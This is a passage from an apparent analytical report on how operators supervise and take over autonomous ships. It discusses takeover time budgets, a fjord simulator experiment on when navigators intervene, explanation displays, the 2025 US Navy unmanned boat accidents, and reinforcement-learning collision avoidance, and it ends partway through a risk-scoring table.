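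Kaarstad and colleagues also found that workload was higher with three ships than with one. Neither team's comparison shows how performance changes with two ships or with more than three. Yet designers in MUNIN, a European project on unmanned merchant ships in which Porathe took part, planned for one operator to monitor up to six ships in quiet conditions. By contrast, Singapore's navy assigns two people to each patrol vessel, though one of them looks after the weapons and other equipment.

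### Captains who have to reach the bridge

When a junior officer calls a merchant captain to the bridge, the captain already has to take control of a ship they have not been watching. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used these calls as a stand-in for a takeover from software. They surveyed 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had received emergency calls, an average of about 11 each over their careers.

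The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For routine calls the figure was 6.1 minutes. The researchers then asked about particular emergencies:

| | Most recent emergency | Most stressful emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the captain needed | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time available | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

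These averages leave a comfortable margin, but some captains would have had none. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes, more than the average captain had in the most stressful cases. Experience made no difference to the estimates. All the estimates come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console does not have to make. So they should be longer than takeover times in an operations centre, though the survey cannot show by how much.

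In the crossing described earlier, two vessels were 18 minutes from a collision. If the software handed over control four minutes before the collision and the operator needed 3.1 minutes to act, 54 seconds would remain. The same 60-degree turn to starboard would then leave only about 200 metres between the vessels, even if the hull responded immediately. If the software handed over control ten minutes before the collision, the turn would leave about 0.8 nautical miles.

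Captains rated alarms as less effective than the junior officer's handover. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains called the handover effective and one called it ineffective, while 18 called the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment effective and 11 called them ineffective. An officer can explain that the other ship has ignored two radio calls and that the steering feels slow, but an operator ashore who takes over from software has only the software's reports and what the cameras and other sensors show.

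### Displays for catching up

Porathe proposed a window that opens when the software requests help. It shows only the information needed for the problem, the software's interpretation of the problem and the available actions. In his example of a vessel crossing from the right, a solid green line marks the course the software has selected, with a number for its level of certainty. Dashed green lines mark other courses that comply with the collision regulations, and yellow and red lines mark courses that do not. The operator can click another line to choose it. A timer counts down to when the software will act if the operator does not respond.

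Under his proposal, the software always has a plan and may already be carrying it out when the window opens. A slow operator loses the chance to improve the plan, but the software still controls the vessel. He intended the display for decisions between one and ten minutes ahead and wanted the software alone to handle anything faster. By that standard, the 20-second window in Veitch's experiment is too short to leave the decision to an operator, and the 60-second window is only just long enough.

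Porathe did not test the idea with users. He acknowledged its main weakness, which is that the window opens only if the software recognises the problem and shows the right information only if the diagnosis is correct. The window would help with handovers but do little for takeovers. Veitch's finding that participants did worse without decision support is encouraging for displays of this kind, but a system that offers different information, or offers it wrongly, could have a different effect.

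*Foundation models on the bridge* addresses the other half of Porathe's idea, having the vessel do something safe while the operator catches up. It proposes using vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, to recognise hazards and choose a safety manoeuvre that the operator can override at any time. The aim is to let one person supervise several vessels, but the researchers evaluated only one, so they did not test whether this would reduce the overlap problem.

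A workstation called Prometheus gives the operator some of what a watchkeeper aboard sees, hears and feels. NTNU researchers, including Veitch and Alsos, developed it in seven rounds of design and testing, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* (2025). It began as a single screen in a van and became a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. Camera images dominate the display, which also shows clearly whether the operator or the software is in control. This helps prevent a dangerous mix-up in which neither is steering.

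The team tested Prometheus with a small autonomous ferry, milliAmpere1. Ocean Autonomy Cluster, an industry network, reports that Prometheus substantially improved situation awareness and reduced mental effort, but gives no figures. The claim would be easy to check by repeating the 32-person experiment with half the participants at Prometheus and half at an ordinary console. The test should be run with three vessels as well as one, because a cockpit that surrounds the operator with the view from one ferry may work well for that ferry but make the other two easier to forget.

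### From ferries to warships

The three clearest results probably apply to naval operators too, at least in direction, since there is no obvious reason why a sailor would do better with more vessels, less time or no decision support. The size of the effects may differ. Trained sailors would know their console better than the volunteers did, which should help them, but they would also stand longer watches and would not be expecting emergencies.

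An enemy changes the problem more than any of these, because it can jam the link just as the operator needs to take control, or send a false AIS signal that makes empty water look busy. A sailor who loses the picture has to consider whether the cause is weather, a fault or an attack, since each calls for a different response. None of the experiment's five factors covers enemy interference. A naval version could add a sixth by interrupting the link for ten seconds in the middle of some interventions, which would use up half of a 20-second window.

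Some civilian remedies would work badly in war. The MUNIN project wanted ships to stop if they lost contact, but a stationary vessel is an easy target. Porathe preferred a response that depends on the surroundings, such as continuing on course in an empty ocean or leaving a busy shipping lane before stopping. He also suggested running a copy of the vessel's software ashore to show the operator what the vessel was probably doing while the link was down. He thought this would help only during short interruptions. Under prolonged jamming, the copy would continue to show a plausible picture after the real situation had changed, and an operator might act on it. A vessel at sea that continuously transmits panoramic video is also easier for an enemy to locate.

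Frizell and Weir (2024) focus on defence in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* and stress the importance of allocating functions, which means deciding which tasks people should do and which software should do. The evidence on takeover times suggests one way to divide them. If operators need more than 20 seconds to take control, a navy should not rely on them to prevent a collision that is 20 seconds away. Operators would change the plan minutes earlier, and the vessel would need its own tested response for the final moments.

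Operators must also be willing to take control in the time they have. Aarset (2026), in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, reports that the NTNU researchers Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos have asked whether penalties for taking control could influence safety decisions. Navies may unintentionally create a similar pressure. If a programme advertises how many miles its vessel has sailed autonomously, every takeover counts against that record, and an unsure operator may wait a little longer before intervening.

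## An experiment on knowing when to intervene

An operator who hesitates to take control may be right, because intervening when the software is handling a situation well can create danger. Norwegian researchers tested whether navigators could tell the software's good decisions from its bad ones in 56 simulator runs set in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway. Half the runs required the navigator to leave the software alone, whereas both events in the Trondheim experiment called for action. Almost all the evidence in this section is civilian.

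### Eight encounters in a fjord

The navigators in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) were seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. They played the part of someone in an operations centre who is in charge of eight vessels and knows where they are, but not what each is doing. When a vessel met a situation that required a human check, the navigator received an alert and went to a simulated ship's bridge with radar, engine and rudder controls, and two electronic charts. One chart showed the software's proposed manoeuvre as a dotted red line.

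The navigator then had one to two minutes to accept the plan or take control. If the navigator did not intervene, the autopilot followed the dotted line. This arrangement falls between a handover and a takeover, because the software gives a warning but keeps control, and its plan may be wrong. Sometimes the plan was to hold course and speed because the navigator's vessel was the stand-on vessel.

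Each navigator faced the same eight scenarios in random order. The researchers chose them from a record of 1,010 real ferry crossings. In several of the original encounters, ships had deviated from the collision regulations. The navigators supervised an 80-metre container ship in a part of the fjord three to four nautical miles wide, with ferries crossing its path.

An experienced navigator, not autonomy software, had drawn the proposals in advance, and the participants did not know this. Everyone therefore judged the same plans, but the bad ones reflected a seafarer's idea of how software fails. Real software might make stranger mistakes, such as planning a route as if a nearby boat did not exist.

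### Right answers and scores

Three experts independently judged whether an intervention was necessary in each scenario. The method leaves out any scenario on which they disagree. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes the encounters that are probably the hardest to supervise.

"Necessary" also has a fairly mild meaning here. Madsen and colleagues report that four of the eight proposals were sub-optimal but none would have caused a collision. A navigator who accepted a sub-optimal proposal missed a better manoeuvre. People may be better at spotting a plan that would cause a collision, so the experiment could underestimate how well they catch the worst errors.

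The researchers calculated three scores:

sensitivity = necessary interventions made in time / runs that needed an intervention

specificity = runs correctly left alone / runs that needed no intervention

accuracy = correct decisions / all runs

One navigator intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, including all four that needed it. That gives a sensitivity of 1 (4/4), a specificity of 0.25 (1/4) and an accuracy of 0.625 (5/8). The published results also show perfect sensitivity and low specificity for this navigator. A sensitivity of 1 means little on its own, because anyone who takes control every time will have it.

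Another navigator intervened only twice. At least one intervention was necessary, because it came in a scenario where all seven navigators rightly took control. If the other was necessary too, this navigator had a sensitivity of 0.5, a specificity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.75, which is higher than the first navigator's accuracy despite two missed interventions. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed dangers and needless takeovers, which few navies would consider equally bad.

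### Good results in simple traffic

Over all 56 runs, the number of missed interventions happened to equal the number of needless ones. Because 28 of the runs needed no intervention and 28 did, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all equal. They were no higher than 75%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin, because navigators intervened needlessly in at least seven runs. Five of these interventions were in one scenario, and the navigator who took control seven times made at least two more in other scenarios.

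Accuracy varied far more between scenarios than this single figure shows. It was 1 in the scenario where all seven rightly intervened, and 2/7, or 0.29, in the one with five needless interventions. In the latter scenario, the traffic did not follow the rules, because a ferry that should have kept its course gave way to a larger cruise ship. Two of the five interventions led to a close-quarters situation, in which vessels come dangerously near each other. Interviews afterwards showed that neither navigator had noticed, and both thought they had understood the situation and acted well.

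The navigators did well in simple encounters, where the plan is fairly easy to understand. If one ship approaches from starboard and the dotted line bends to starboard, the software has evidently detected the ship and is giving way. Five of the seven told Madsen and colleagues that plans were much harder to understand when they took account of more than one ship. In one encounter, two ships approached from starboard. The line passed behind the first, then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but it looked as if it turned to port and passed ahead of both. The plan was still sub-optimal, so taking control would have been the right decision even for a navigator who did so because they had misread it.

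The scores also make some needless interventions look more foolish than they were. Several navigators said they agreed with the proposed manoeuvre and took control to carry it out sooner, which is often good seamanship. A button to approve the plan and start it immediately would have prevented these errors, even if the navigators' judgement had stayed the same.

### When nearly every plan is sound

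Half the plans in the experiment were poor, but no navy would send a vessel to sea with software that bad. Suppose instead that one proposed manoeuvre in 100 is faulty, and that an operator has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%, the highest the pooled results allow. Out of 10,000 proposals, the operator would make these decisions:

| | Operator intervenes | Operator accepts the plan |
|---|---|---|
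| 100 faulty plans | 75 | 25 |
| 9,900 sound plans | 2,475 | 7,425 |

Only 75 of the 2,550 interventions, about 3%, would be warranted. Catching all 100 faults would raise that share only to 3.9%. For half the interventions to be warranted with sensitivity still at 75%, specificity would have to exceed 99%.

Most needless interventions would probably do no harm, but there are 33 of them for each fault corrected. If one in 33 created a problem as serious as the fault it was meant to prevent, the operator would do as much harm as good. In the confusing ferry scenario, two in five led to a close-quarters situation. Each needless intervention also takes attention away from any other vessels the operator is supervising. Veitch and colleagues found that operators performed worse with three vessels and when they had little time.

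The calculation assumes that operators behave the same way when faults are rare, which is unlikely. Someone who has seen 99 sound plans will probably be more willing to accept the hundredth. Needless interventions would then fall, but so would the share of faults caught. Measuring this with 30 faulty plans among 3,000 would take 100 hours at two minutes per plan.

### Trusting too much and too little

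Operators' trust is well calibrated when they rely on the software in situations it handles well and doubt it elsewhere. Too much trust leads them to accept faulty plans, and too little leads them to reject sound ones. The researchers suspected both problems among their navigators, since some intervened very quickly and others hardly at all.

The navigators' ratings support this suspicion. They marked their opinion of the system on a line from very bad to very good, and Madsen and colleagues converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100%. Everyone had seen the same eight proposals, yet ratings of the system's reliability ranged from 19% to 98%, with an average of 61%. The navigators' comfort with relying on the system for critical decisions averaged only 44%. All seven nevertheless thought such a system would be helpful, and one called it "really helpful as a starting point".

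Navigators' self-reported understanding of the software's reasoning was not clearly linked to their accuracy or to how often they intervened. With only seven participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment can't rule out a link. But it gives a navy no reason to pass operators because they say they understand the software.

*Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports both kinds of concern among working seafarers. One does not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of over four metres unless it takes the bad-weather route that crews use. This distrust is useful because it concerns a specific condition, so an instructor can test it and either confirm or correct it. Another seafarer complains that "crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything".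 The Storfjorden experiment could not detect that problem because an alert preceded every decision. Its best navigator might still have missed a dangerous crossing that the software failed to detect.

Making operators more suspicious in general would also do harm, because even imperfect advice can help them. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues gave participants a simplified naval task in which they had to find out which of six other ships was hostile. An imperfect aid highlighted the most likely one. Participants often followed its advice, which made them faster and more accurate.

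### Whether explanations help

One way to improve calibration is to show operators more of the software's reasoning. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes the aim as making clear what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The Storfjorden navigators had only the dotted line, and all seven wanted to be able to fast-forward the encounter to see how the plan would turn out. Four wanted to know which collision rules the software was applying, and three wanted to see which ships it had taken into account.

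The list of ships is probably the best protection against errors in the software's picture of the traffic. If radar shows a boat that is missing from the list, the operator has a definite reason to take control. A fast-forward function based on the same faulty picture would still show a safe passage.

In an experiment with nautical students and licensed navigators, some of the same researchers tried adding such information in layers (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*). The participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every part of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Madsen's slides, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), give a more favourable summary, with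 better performance and prediction.

Both accounts can be true. Passive operators make fewer needless interventions, which raises their scores when most plans are sound, but they may also accept a faulty plan. A fair test of any explanation therefore needs separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

A larger experiment, reported in the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tested four levels of information with 34 navigators and 16 traffic situations. More information improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what it had decided and planned. That delay may be a problem for an operator who has 60 seconds to intervene rather than an hour.

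The most recent work tries to keep the explanation short. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, developed explanations that compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative the operator might have expected. Their software gives every possible manoeuvre separate penalties, for example for collision risk, breaking the rules and leaving the planned course, and chooses the one with the lowest total. To explain why it is not turning to port, it finds the port turn with the lowest total and reports the penalty on which its own plan does better by the widest margin. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

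| Penalty | Starboard turn (proposed) | Port turn |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 5 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 9 |
| Leaving the planned course | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 17 |

The starboard turn's largest advantage, nine points, is on the rules. The display would show the rule that favours it and leave out that the port turn stays closer to the planned course. This gives the operator one reason to check instead of a table of numbers.

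Jose and colleagues showed these explanations to four experienced officers, who accepted or declined a proposed manoeuvre in each of four simulated encounters. The explanations helped the officers understand what the software was trying to achieve and were most useful when several vessels were nearby. They could also increase workload, so the researchers suggest showing them only on request or in certain situations. That seems sensible, since operators have little need for an explanation of an ordinary turn to starboard. However, the reactions of four officers are not enough to show whether explanations lead to better decisions.

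The simulation also gave the software the exact position of every other vessel. At sea, a program that had failed to detect a fishing boat could still explain clearly and truthfully why it chose a course that would hit the boat. Such explanations can expose bad priorities, such as too small a penalty for passing close ahead, but they do little to reveal sensing errors. They may even make a faulty plan more persuasive. Repeating the Storfjorden runs with and without explanations, using some plans that overlook a boat, would show whether explanations lead operators to reject more or fewer of the faulty plans.

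### From experiment to qualification test

The same method could help a navy decide who is ready to supervise a vessel alone. Experts usually judge simulator performance subjectively, and *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* cites research that casts doubt on the reliability of such judgements. In the Storfjorden method, experts assess the scenarios beforehand and every candidate faces the same ones. A navy could set separate pass marks for sensitivity and specificity, so that a candidate could not pass by always taking control or by never doing so.

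Eight scenarios would be far too few. A candidate who catches only half of all faulty plans has a 1 in 16 chance of catching four out of four. To show with 95% confidence that someone catches at least 90%, a test would need 29 faulty plans, and the candidate would have to catch every one. Adding 29 sound plans would bring the test to nearly five hours, at five minutes per plan. A navy could spread these runs over several weeks of ordinary simulator training.

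Examiners would also need to ask candidates for their reasons, to distinguish someone who understood a bad plan from someone who misread it, or a needless takeover from an early start on a good manoeuvre. Some runs should begin without an alert, to test whether candidates find problems themselves. Researchers at Newcastle University studied a related skill in a much larger group. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) analyses how 60 seafarers recognised and diagnosed a fault when a sophisticated autopilot failed during a simulated watch.

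A naval test would also have to replace the scripted plans with ones from the software that candidates will supervise, including examples of its known mistakes. Experts would find it harder to agree on the right answers, because the Storfjorden navigators only had to get a container ship safely past ferries, while a naval operator may have orders to stay close to another vessel or reach a position by a certain time. An expert from the merchant fleet might call for an intervention where a naval officer would accept the smaller margin. If the navy dropped every scenario on which its experts disagreed, it could end up testing operators only on the parts of the job that least resemble a military mission.

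## Two accidents in US Navy tests off California in 2025

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had two accidents with small unmanned boats off California. In the first, a boat acted on a command that nobody had meant to send. The Norwegian researchers' simulated tests of operators' judgement did not include this kind of fault. The Navy has published little about the accidents, and most of the detail comes from journalists and their anonymous sources.

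### What happened, and who says so

The first accident happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025 in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. A support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of the harbour when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy called the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol, and rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said a preliminary investigation indicated that the vessel had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

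The command did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. It also declined to confirm that the vessel was a GARC, the 16-foot (5-metre) boat from BlackSea Technologies that the trainees in Gdynia later learned to control. Four people told Reuters that BlackSea had made the vessel, according to the agency's investigation, published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says a human participant issued the command, which the Navy has not confirmed.

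In July, during another naval test, one unmanned boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which two sources verified. The landscape matched other images of the area, and one boat carried the name GARC-096. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled grey boat by sight as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the black boat as a GARC. The GARC was travelling fast when it hit a wave and rose out of the water, and it appeared to continue on its course after the impact.

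| | 23 June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Navy's public account | An inadvertent command started the towed vessel's engine | None; the Navy declined to comment |
| Video | None known | A fast boat rides over a motionless one |
| Unnamed sources | BlackSea made the vessel | A software problem preceded the collision |
| Still unknown | Who or what sent the command | Whether the second boat was steering itself |

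An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software faults and human error caused both accidents, including a failure of communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from an outside supplier. This is the only public explanation that covers both accidents, and it relies on one person. The source described the accidents together, so it is unclear which failures contributed to which accident.

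More than a year later, the Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation of either accident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) repeats the explanation in its record of the June accident, but the only report it lists is DefenseScoop's article. The record also names autonomy software among the systems that may have been involved, although the Navy has not said that any was running during the tow.

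### Why a towed boat could start its engine

No public account explains why the engine could still start, so the possibilities here are inferred from how such boats generally work. The engine may accept commands from an operator's console, a separate safety remote control, the autonomy software or a technician's laptop. In April the Navy had announced that authorised personnel would control its small unmanned boats remotely as they left and entered the local harbours (Verbis, 2025, *Increase in Small Boat Activity, around Naval Base Ventura County, Local Harbors*). A live remote-control link would therefore have been normal there. Someone could have selected the wrong boat, or a program could have sent an ordinary command at the wrong time, and either would fit the description "inadvertent".

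The operators' screens may not have helped, because a boat under tow at 4 knots looks the same on a chart as one motoring at 4 knots. Unless the console also shows that the engine is off and a towline is attached, an operator who selects the boat by mistake has no obvious reason to stop.

The crew of the support boat would have had little time to react. Suppose the towline is 10 metres long and the towed boat begins to accelerate at 1 metre per second every second. If the boats' lengths are ignored, the towed boat draws level after 4.5 seconds. After 6.3 seconds it is 10 metres ahead and moving 12 knots faster than the support boat, and the line pulls tight again. If the line leads off to one side at that moment, it can pull the support boat over, a danger tug crews call girting. The Navy's description is consistent with girting, but the Navy has not said exactly how the boat capsized.

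Six seconds is too short to rely on someone releasing the line, so the engine should be unable to start during a tow. The simplest protection is a physical switch that cuts off the starter or the fuel. Someone on the support boat could turn the switch and see that it was off before attaching the line. A "tow" setting in the software would be weaker because it might depend on the same computers that passed on the wrong command.

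The engine should be available during a tow because if the towline breaks near rocks, an unmanned boat with no power will drift onto them, and nobody is aboard to drop an anchor. But the support crew could keep the key and restart the engine if necessary. The Navy said it was introducing additional safety procedures after the accident but did not describe them. A rule against touching the console during a tow would help only if a person had sent the command.

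### Why a second boat could hit a stalled one

In July, one boat stopped where another could hit it, and the second boat failed to avoid it. The public accounts partly explain the stop but give almost no explanation of why the second boat didn't avoid the first. They do not specify whether the GARC was choosing its own route, following a fixed one or under remote control.

If the GARC was steering itself, its sensors may have missed a low grey boat among the waves. It may also have relied on positions that the boats in the test sent to one another. If so, a fault that stopped the Corsair could also have stopped its messages, and the GARC's software might have kept predicting the Corsair's position along its old course. The tracking program on the Charles River does this for up to five seconds when it loses an echo. If a boat stalled at 20 knots, its predicted position after half a minute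 would be about 300 metres from its real one.

The GARC's software may also have wrongly expected the Corsair to give way. The GARC came from the Corsair's starboard side, so the Corsair would have been the give-way vessel if both boats had been working normally on crossing courses. Under Rule 18, however, power-driven vessels must keep clear of a vessel "not under command", meaning one that exceptional circumstances prevent from manoeuvring. A program that classifies encounters mainly by heading may not recognise this condition and may treat a drifting boat as one that is about to turn away. A larger ship would signal the condition with two red lights or two black balls, but the rules do not require boats under 12 metres to show them.

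Anyone steering or supervising the GARC probably had little time to react. The reports do not give its speed, but at 30 knots a boat covers 300 metres in just over 19 seconds, and takeovers in the experiments on inland vessels needed at least 20. Anyone trying to diagnose the Corsair's fault was presumably looking at the Corsair. The reports also do not say how many boats each operator was watching.

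When a boat stalls, the most useful response may be to stop the other boats before looking for the fault. In a closed test area, several boats drifting slowly are less dangerous than one moving fast towards a stalled boat. The organisers can also keep boats further apart. A gap of 500 metres gives an operator 32 seconds to react at 30 knots and 65 seconds at 15 knots. Organisers cannot keep swarming boats that far apart for a whole test, but they can start with wide gaps and narrow them once the boats have shown that they can avoid a stopped one.

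### Boats and software from different suppliers

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats relied on Anduril's Lattice software. As they drifted, they became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel were still towing them ashore at 9 a.m. the next day. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

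Accounts differ on how many boats idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which also summarises the newspaper's article, puts the number at more than a dozen. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company refers to "several" boats in what appears to be the same episode. Anduril says it fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large exercises are the right place to find such problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

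Anduril has a point that it is better to discover a fault in an exercise than in a war, but the sailors were worried about the safety of people in the exercise. Engineers can check for conflicting assumptions at a pier before sending 30 boats to sea. There is no public evidence that the boats in the July collision were using Lattice or that the same fault had returned.

An invented example shows how two products can each work as intended and still fail together. The autonomy software sends a message to the boat's onboard controller every second. The controller's makers programmed it to idle the engine after five seconds without a message and keep it idle until someone resets the controller. The software's makers assumed that any gap under ten seconds is harmless. If the connection fails for seven seconds, the controller idles the engine and then rejects every speed command. The software continues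 the mission, and the operator's console may show the boat moving while it is adrift.

A command can also arrive too late. If a program stores a command to start the engine while the connection is down and delivers it when the connection returns, the boat may already be under tow. Engineers can guard against this by marking each command with the time and having the controller discard any that are more than a second old. But if the controller's clock runs two seconds ahead of the software's, it will discard good commands as well, and the boat will stop. A safeguard against an accident like June's could therefore help cause one like July's. Engineers have to test for both dangers together, because making the controller reject more commands reduces one and increases the other.

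Ukraine's sea drones avoid some of this complexity. They are mainly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, according to the Reuters investigation in Dawn, while the US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. Remote control can also fail, especially under jamming, but fewer programs can start the engine.

### What simulators and joint tests could find

Operators can practise handling uncertainty about a boat's mode, which determines whose commands it will accept. A boat may be idle, under remote control or on an autonomous mission. The mode the operator assumes may differ from the one recorded in the software or the onboard controller, and those two may also differ from each other. For example, an operator who thinks a boat is safely idle may tell a support crew to attach a line while the autonomy software is waiting to resume the mission.

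An instructor could give a trainee three simulated boats, put one under tow and stall another in the path of the third. The trainee would have to stop the third boat before investigating the stall, and confirm which boat was selected before sending any engine command. The exercise would also test the console. If several good trainees select the towed boat by mistake, the designers should change the display instead of relying on more practice.

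Simulator training is much less likely to expose a conflict between two suppliers' products. Even if the simulator runs the real autonomy software, it may use an imitation of the boat's onboard controller. The imitation waits for a missing message as long as its programmers think the real controller does, and they may be wrong. To find the conflict, engineers have to connect the real controller, software and radio, prevent the propeller from turning, and deliberately interrupt the connections.

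Four sources of command, three conditions of the boat (idle, under tow and on a mission) and three conditions of the link (working, down and just restored) give 36 combinations. At ten minutes each, engineers could test them all in six hours. But a fault may appear only when the boat changes from one combination to another, and there are 36 × 35 = 1,260 possible changes. Testing those would take 210 hours, so engineers would need to automate most of the tests. They would also have to repeat the tests for each pairing of boat and software, and after any update that affects how the two communicate.

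This work is hard to fit into a programme that is buying boats quickly. By August 2025 BlackSea was producing dozens of GARCs a month, according to procurement records cited by Reuters. The Maritime Executive reports that Congress had also just provided $174 million for an autonomy test centre, in a law that set aside $3.6 billion for small and medium USVs. The centre could run joint tests that no single supplier is responsible for, if the Navy gives it the software versions that crews will use.

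Some parts of the July collision would be hard to find by either method. A pier test would not include the wave that lifted the GARC, and a simulator might not model a boat leaving the water. To learn how waves affect a fast boat's ability to turn or stop, engineers would need trials at sea, preferably with an inflatable target in place of another vessel.

### The paused contract and the Navy's next steps

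After the June accident, everyone in the training activity held a safety stand-down, halting normal work to review the hazards. The July collision led the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, to indefinitely pause a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two people told Reuters. L3Harris was one of the companies whose autonomy software controlled some of the vessels.

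The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision. The public reports do not identify the software aboard either boat, and the Defense Innovation Unit declined to comment. Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomous software, said that L3Harris "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. It is not publicly clear whether the contract has resumed.

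The paused work was probably part of a project to control hundreds or even thousands of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at once. L3Harris (2024) announced that the Defense Innovation Unit had chosen the company in November 2024 to develop a prototype for this. At that scale, stalls would be routine. If 1,000 boats each stalled once in 200 hours of operation, an average of five would stall every hour. Each boat would need to detect a stopped neighbour with its own sensors, because the neighbour might be unable to report that it had stopped.

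The Pentagon also put the Navy's acquisition office for unmanned vessels under review and might restructure or close it, four people told Reuters. They attributed the review to a series of setbacks. The office already had troubles before both accidents. In April a senior Pentagon aide publicly suggested that its work duplicated other programmes, and in May the Navy removed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after an inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. In July the deputy defence secretary questioned whether some of the vessels were worth their cost. Even so, the office began accepting proposals in August for the much larger Modular Attack Surface Craft.

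After the accidents, the Navy gave GARCs more dangerous work. On 17 July 2026 Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32 drove one with an explosive warhead into the retired assault ship *Peleliu*, leaving a large hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). A second GARC filmed the strike. Sandboxx (2026) reports that the boats used Lattice. The strike shows that the boat and its software could complete a planned run at a large, stationary target, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle a lost connection during a tow.

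No similar collision between the Navy's unmanned boats seems to have been publicly reported since July 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public learned of both accidents from journalists, and of the second about a month late. The Navy has not published how many hours its small boats have sailed or how often their engines have started or stalled unintentionally, so outsiders cannot work out whether either problem has become rarer. Records of harmless cases would be especially useful, because an engine that starts unexpectedly at a pier can reveal the same fault as one that starts under tow, before anyone is in the water.

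## Teaching and testing collision avoidance in simulation

In the July 2025 collision off California, one unmanned boat ran over another that had stalled in its path. Developers want to know long before a boat goes to sea whether its software would turn away in time. They use simulation first to teach the software to avoid collisions and then to test it. Almost all the public research on this teaching and testing is civilian, including the learning experiments and the ferry project described below.

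### What a learning vessel senses and controls

In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues trained a simulated vessel through trial and error with rewards to follow a route and keep clear of traffic. The vessel was a mathematical model of CyberShip II, a 1:70 replica of a supply ship, and the simulated sea had no wind, waves or current.

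The program is a neural network that chooses, at each step, how hard to push the vessel forward and how hard to turn it. It receives six numbers about the vessel's own motion and its place on the route: forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn, distance from the route, and two heading errors. One heading error is measured against a point further along the route, and the other against the route's direction at that point.

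Everything else comes from simulated distance sensors that cover all directions out to 1,500 metres. When the researchers fed in every reading separately, performance stopped improving while it was still poor, so they grouped the readings into sectors, narrow ahead and wide astern, and reduced each sector to three numbers. The first, closeness, is based on how far the vessel could travel in that sector before the gaps between obstacles became too narrow for its hull. It uses a logarithmic scale, so a given change in distance matters more when it is nearby. A change from 10 to 100 metres lowers closeness from 0.67 to 0.37, while a change from 510 to 600 metres lowers it only from 0.15 to 0.13. The other two numbers give the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle.

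These shortcuts make learning manageable, but they discard information. If two ships are in the same sector, the program receives the velocity of only the nearer one, and it has no measure of either ship's size. The simulator also supplies the velocity directly, whereas a real vessel would have to estimate it and would sometimes be wrong. The research boat on the Charles River, for example, estimates velocity from successive turns of its radar.

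### Paying the program to obey the rules

The collision regulations call for "early and substantial" action, which nobody can reward without first defining it. Larsen and colleagues got round this by penalising collision risk, because ships that obey Rules 14 to 16 (head-on meetings, crossings and the duties of the give-way vessel) will usually keep the risk low. For each ship in range, the simulator calculates

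risk = 0.3 × √(D × T) + 0.2 × B + 0.3 × R + 0.2 × V

| Score | What it measures | When it is highest |
|---|---|---|
| D | Distance at the closest point of approach | 320 metres or less |
| T | Time until that point | The ship is on a collision course and already within 320 metres |
| B | Bearing of the other ship | Ahead, up to 45 degrees to starboard or 22.5 to port |
| R | Present distance | Within eight lengths of own vessel |
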